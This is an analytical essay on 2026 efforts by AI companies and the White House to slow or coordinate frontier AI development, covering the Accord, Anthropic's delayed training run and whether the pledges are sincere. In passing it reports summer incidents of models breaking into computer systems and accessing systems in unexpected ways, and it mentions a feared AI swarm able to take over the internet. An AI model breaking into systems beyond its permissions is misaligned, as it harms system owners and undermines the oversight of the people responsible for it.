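The other endorsements arrived within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk was first, writing "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis thought the direction was correct but added that "the details need working through". None of them named a date or a limit in the words Berkowitz quotes. That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

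OpenAI slowed some of its work in September. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on 28 September it called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In an interview released on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, leaders of six companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord, which sets out four layers of controls and audits. The Accord contains no penalty for a company that omits a layer, and none of the layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

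### The postponed training run

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

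Much of Anthropic's other work continued. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research had gone on and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Anthropic also kept releasing products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, lists Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. But the company held back some newer models from general release until it had better tools for detecting misuse.

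Anthropic had also disclosed the delay earlier than the headlines suggested. Tech Trenches reports that in its filing for the share sale, dated 26 October, Anthropic told investors it had decided to put off pre-training a new model "for more than a month". The November essay added the delay's length and dates, and described a trial of a 14-day wait before a new model may help to build its successors. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the wait.

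A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the two wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Altman called the proposed limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. In one promise that outsiders can check, OpenAI said it would publish its progress on perplexity, its proposed measure of capability, even though rivals could learn something from the figures.

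The Accord acquired its first dates on 3 December, when members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of all six companies. CNA (2026) gives the terms from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for setting up internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

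The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the board meeting is only a target for the companies, and the White House statement mentioned no consequence for missing any deadline.

### How much six weeks costs

By Epoch AI's measure, the median time in the lead is about seven weeks, so a six-week delay might seem to take away nearly one full period in the lead from Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

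But the two periods measure different things. A developer gains or loses the lead when someone releases a model that outsiders can test. Anthropic postponed a model it had not begun to train, so if it loses its position, it will do so months later, when it would otherwise have released that model.

We also can't infer how far ahead a developer is from how long it usually leads. Suppose Anthropic's next model would have come out four weeks before an equally good model from a rival. If the release slips by the full six weeks, Anthropic finishes two weeks behind. If the research that continued makes up half the delay, the release slips by three weeks and Anthropic is still first by one week. With a ten-week lead, it would stay ahead in either case. Rivals' delays matter too, because Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their order if their pauses delayed them equally.

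All of this concerns Anthropic's commercial position. The delay's effect on safety is better judged against the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain for alignment research. It would take nearly nine six-week delays to gain one year, even if continuing research offset none of them. Lifland's AI Futures Project estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

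### Who has paid so far

The table separates statements from promises, and promises from actions:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Type | Who bore a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic suspended riskier training and some cybersecurity tests | Done alone | Anthropic |
| 12 September | Four leading figures called for or endorsed a slower pace | Said | Nobody |
| September | Anthropic, then OpenAI, offered to admit embedded evaluators | Promised separately | Nobody yet |
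| September | OpenAI paused training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Done alone | OpenAI, and customers who wanted the model |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the Accord | Promised jointly | Nobody yet |
| From September | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google planned a standards body | Done jointly | All three, mainly in staff time |
| October and November | Anthropic and OpenAI agreed terms with evaluators | Done alone | Each company, in staff time and risk to its secrets |
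| Autumn | Anthropic postponed pre-training and moved staff to safety work | Done alone | Anthropic |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence | Said | Nobody |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, and OpenAI said it would publish perplexity figures | Promised separately | Each company, if it keeps its promise |
| 3 December | Six companies accepted dates for the Accord's controls | Promised jointly | All six, if they meet the deadlines |

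Companies made every large sacrifice in the table individually, and their joint actions have so far required them to give up little. The table can't include work that a company delayed without saying so, and it has the most detail on Anthropic and OpenAI because they have published the most about what they gave up. After the summer's pauses but before Amodei's first essay, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that ad hoc decisions to slow down were not enough and that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

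### Willing companies held back

One explanation is that the companies do share the goal but the barriers stop them from acting on it together. Their complaints are what we would expect from developers who want to cooperate but doubt that the others will. OpenAI says it took on the burden of its September pause without knowing whether rivals were as careful. Amodei says that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

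The prisoner's dilemma explains the solo sacrifices less well. In it, a developer gains nothing by cooperating alone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic each held back without a promise from the other. Perhaps they lost less than they claim, or a safer model is worth enough to its owner to justify some delay. In either case, small delays would be easier than the companies suggest.

The explanation is also hard to refute, because one can always blame another barrier for a step the companies didn't take. The Accord, for example, doesn't address the pace of AI development, even though the government took part and could have made that discussion legally safer. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may be the reason, or the six companies may simply have preferred not to raise the subject.

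### Whether so few people should find it easy

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research project AI Impacts, argued in April 2026 that coordination on AI should be easy because so few people make the decisions. If she is right, the barriers are a poor excuse, and the lack of a joint slowdown suggests that those people don't want one enough.

The events of 12 September give her argument some support. Four of the most powerful people in the industry publicly endorsed the same idea within nine hours, which would be impossible in an industry with thousands of firms. The laboratory evidence also favours small numbers, since Van Huyck's fixed pairs coordinated far better than his large groups.

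The best reply is that far fewer people can agree to a slowdown than can make it fail. A chief executive answers to a board and to investors, and since 19 November Anthropic's investors have included the public. A Chinese developer or a government that was never part of the discussions could also make an American slowdown fail. Adding three Chinese developers and two governments to the six signatories makes eleven parties. If any one of them could ruin the agreement, each would need about 96 per cent confidence in every other, compared with 92 per cent among six, using the payoffs of the earlier stag hunt.

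Having few decision-makers also creates a legal problem. Cartels are easiest to run when they have few members, so antitrust officials have more reason to be suspicious of an agreement among six AI developers than of one among six hundred.

Some of the few decision-makers are also easier to replace than others. If the head of one leading company agrees to slow down, the head of the next company and anyone who could raise enough money to join the race become more important. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for a short delay, during which nobody new can catch up, and for a first agreement between two or three leaders. It is much weaker for a delay of the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

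### Companies that gain from the words

Others think the companies share the language of safety but not the goal, and profit from using that language. In October 2025, long before his dare and while he was still at the White House, Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties that limited nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe it was a genuine call to slow down, and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

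The companies had something to gain by publicly putting safety first in September. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Sanders was pressing for a ban on the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that this public stance may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The Accord then gave the companies rules they could largely enforce on themselves.

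Anthropic's postponement is open to the same suspicion. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors do not appear to have punished it for caution.

The share price is weak evidence, however. MSCI, a company that compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. Investors could also have learned about the delay from the October filing. Even if the essay raised the price, that wouldn't show why Anthropic had made the decision weeks earlier.

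The filing is better evidence that the delay was real. A company that invented a delay for publicity would be unlikely to reveal it first in the risk factors of a share offering, where a false statement can have legal consequences. Tech Trenches, though scathing about Amodei's essay, concedes for this reason that Anthropic probably did postpone something. Anthropic had also changed its position since June, from wanting all the leading developers to take part in a slowdown to delaying a training run without them by the autumn.

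OpenAI also seems to have done more than talk, since it withheld a model it could have sold. Sacks had proposed his own test: whether the two companies would slow down voluntarily. Within three months both had slowed down somewhat, although each decided for itself how much was enough.

A simple calculation shows why such actions should count for more than endorsements. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 95 per cent of sincere companies and 90 per cent of insincere ones would endorse pacing, an endorsement raises the probability of sincerity only from 50 to 51 per cent. If 60 per cent of sincere companies but only 20 per cent of insincere ones would postpone a major training run, a postponement raises it to 75 per cent. These percentages are invented, and the second result holds only if the company really postpones the run and loses something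 by doing so, which outsiders cannot yet confirm.

But sincerity alone may settle less than either side assumes. Albergotti judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The commentator Liron Shapira, whom he cites, agreed that Anthropic's employees worry about AI but argued that a company with such worries makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. Sincere people can also have good reasons not to stop alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that puts the chance of a good outcome at 80 per cent if it leads and 60 per cent if a rival does. That company would ask everyone to slow down and keep going if they refused, but an insincere company might do the same.

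Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's record as mixed. He writes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious to outsiders.

### Coordination that takes time

It may also be too early to call the attempt a failure. The Accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and its first deadlines followed 65 days later. Meanwhile, evaluators began work at two companies, and three companies kept planning a standards body. On 22 November, Pachocki asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring should improve before each threshold, and eight days later OpenAI proposed a measure. Few of the historical agreements moved this fast. The Montreal Protocol, for example, came 13 years after chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer.

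The Accord also sets dates, which the 2023 White House commitments did not. In November 2024, after Trump won the election, FedScoop asked the sixteen signatories of those commitments whether they would stick to them, for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some said explicitly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The commitments had no explicit rules, so a company could let them lapse without missing a deadline. On 1 January, outsiders will be able to ask each Accord signatory whether it has hired an auditor.

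But progress has been uneven across Amodei's three steps. On the first, two companies have started work on embedded evaluators. On the second, companies are working on common standards but have no joint limit on the pace of development. On the third, the White House has moved towards an incident hotline with China, which could help in an emergency but wouldn't slow development. More time could therefore bring better audits without a slowdown.

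The companies may not have much time. In his September essay, Amodei gave six months as the earliest that a swarm able to take over the internet could appear. That would be mid-March 2027, only six weeks after the last of the Accord's deadlines. If all six companies keep to the schedule, each will by then have an auditor, minimum standards and a board committee that has met perhaps once.

The barriers best explain the behaviour of Anthropic and OpenAI, since both made real sacrifices and both say they need others to join them. The slow growth of coordination explains the Accord's audits well, but not the absence of any limit on pace. A company that has only endorsed an essay and signed the Accord may still be insincere, because both steps required little of it. The case that real coordination is under way would be stronger if auditors used comparable methods at all six companies, and weaker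 if each company chose its own auditor and test or if several missed the deadlines without explanation.

### Whether agreement needs a crisis

People often claim that agreements come from crises more often than from foresight, and several cases fit. American nuclear companies founded INPO within months of the Three Mile Island accident. The chemical industry adopted Responsible Care after Bhopal. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

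A crisis can lower several barriers to coordination at once. Everyone sees it at the same time, which creates common knowledge. It gives people evidence that something has happened when they had been arguing about whether it could, and politicians who had other priorities make time for it.

Foresight has sometimes been enough, though. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms, although no accident had occurred. Researchers largely complied until participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions the following year. The ozone case is mixed. Countries signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, but did not agree on binding restrictions until two years after the report.

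A few famous cases are not enough to show that crises work more often, because we would also need to count the accidents that led to no agreement and the dangers people dealt with so early that few remember them. Responsible Care also shows that an agreement made after a disaster can leave its members' conduct largely unchanged.

The events of 2026 suggest, more narrowly, that a crisis produces agreement about whatever has just gone wrong. The summer's incidents involved models that broke into computer systems, and the Accord's signatories promised to prevent such break-ins. On 3 December they again singled out models that access systems "in unexpected ways". Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI is speeding up its own development. This acceleration has not yet caused an accident the public can see, and the Accord does nothing to slow it.

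Waiting for such an accident would be dangerous if the first one could be too large to recover from. A developer can act with or without one, as Anthropic has done. Axios reported that Anthropic suspended its riskier training in the summer because of incidents it had just discovered. According to Amodei, however, the company postponed its next training run before anything had gone wrong.
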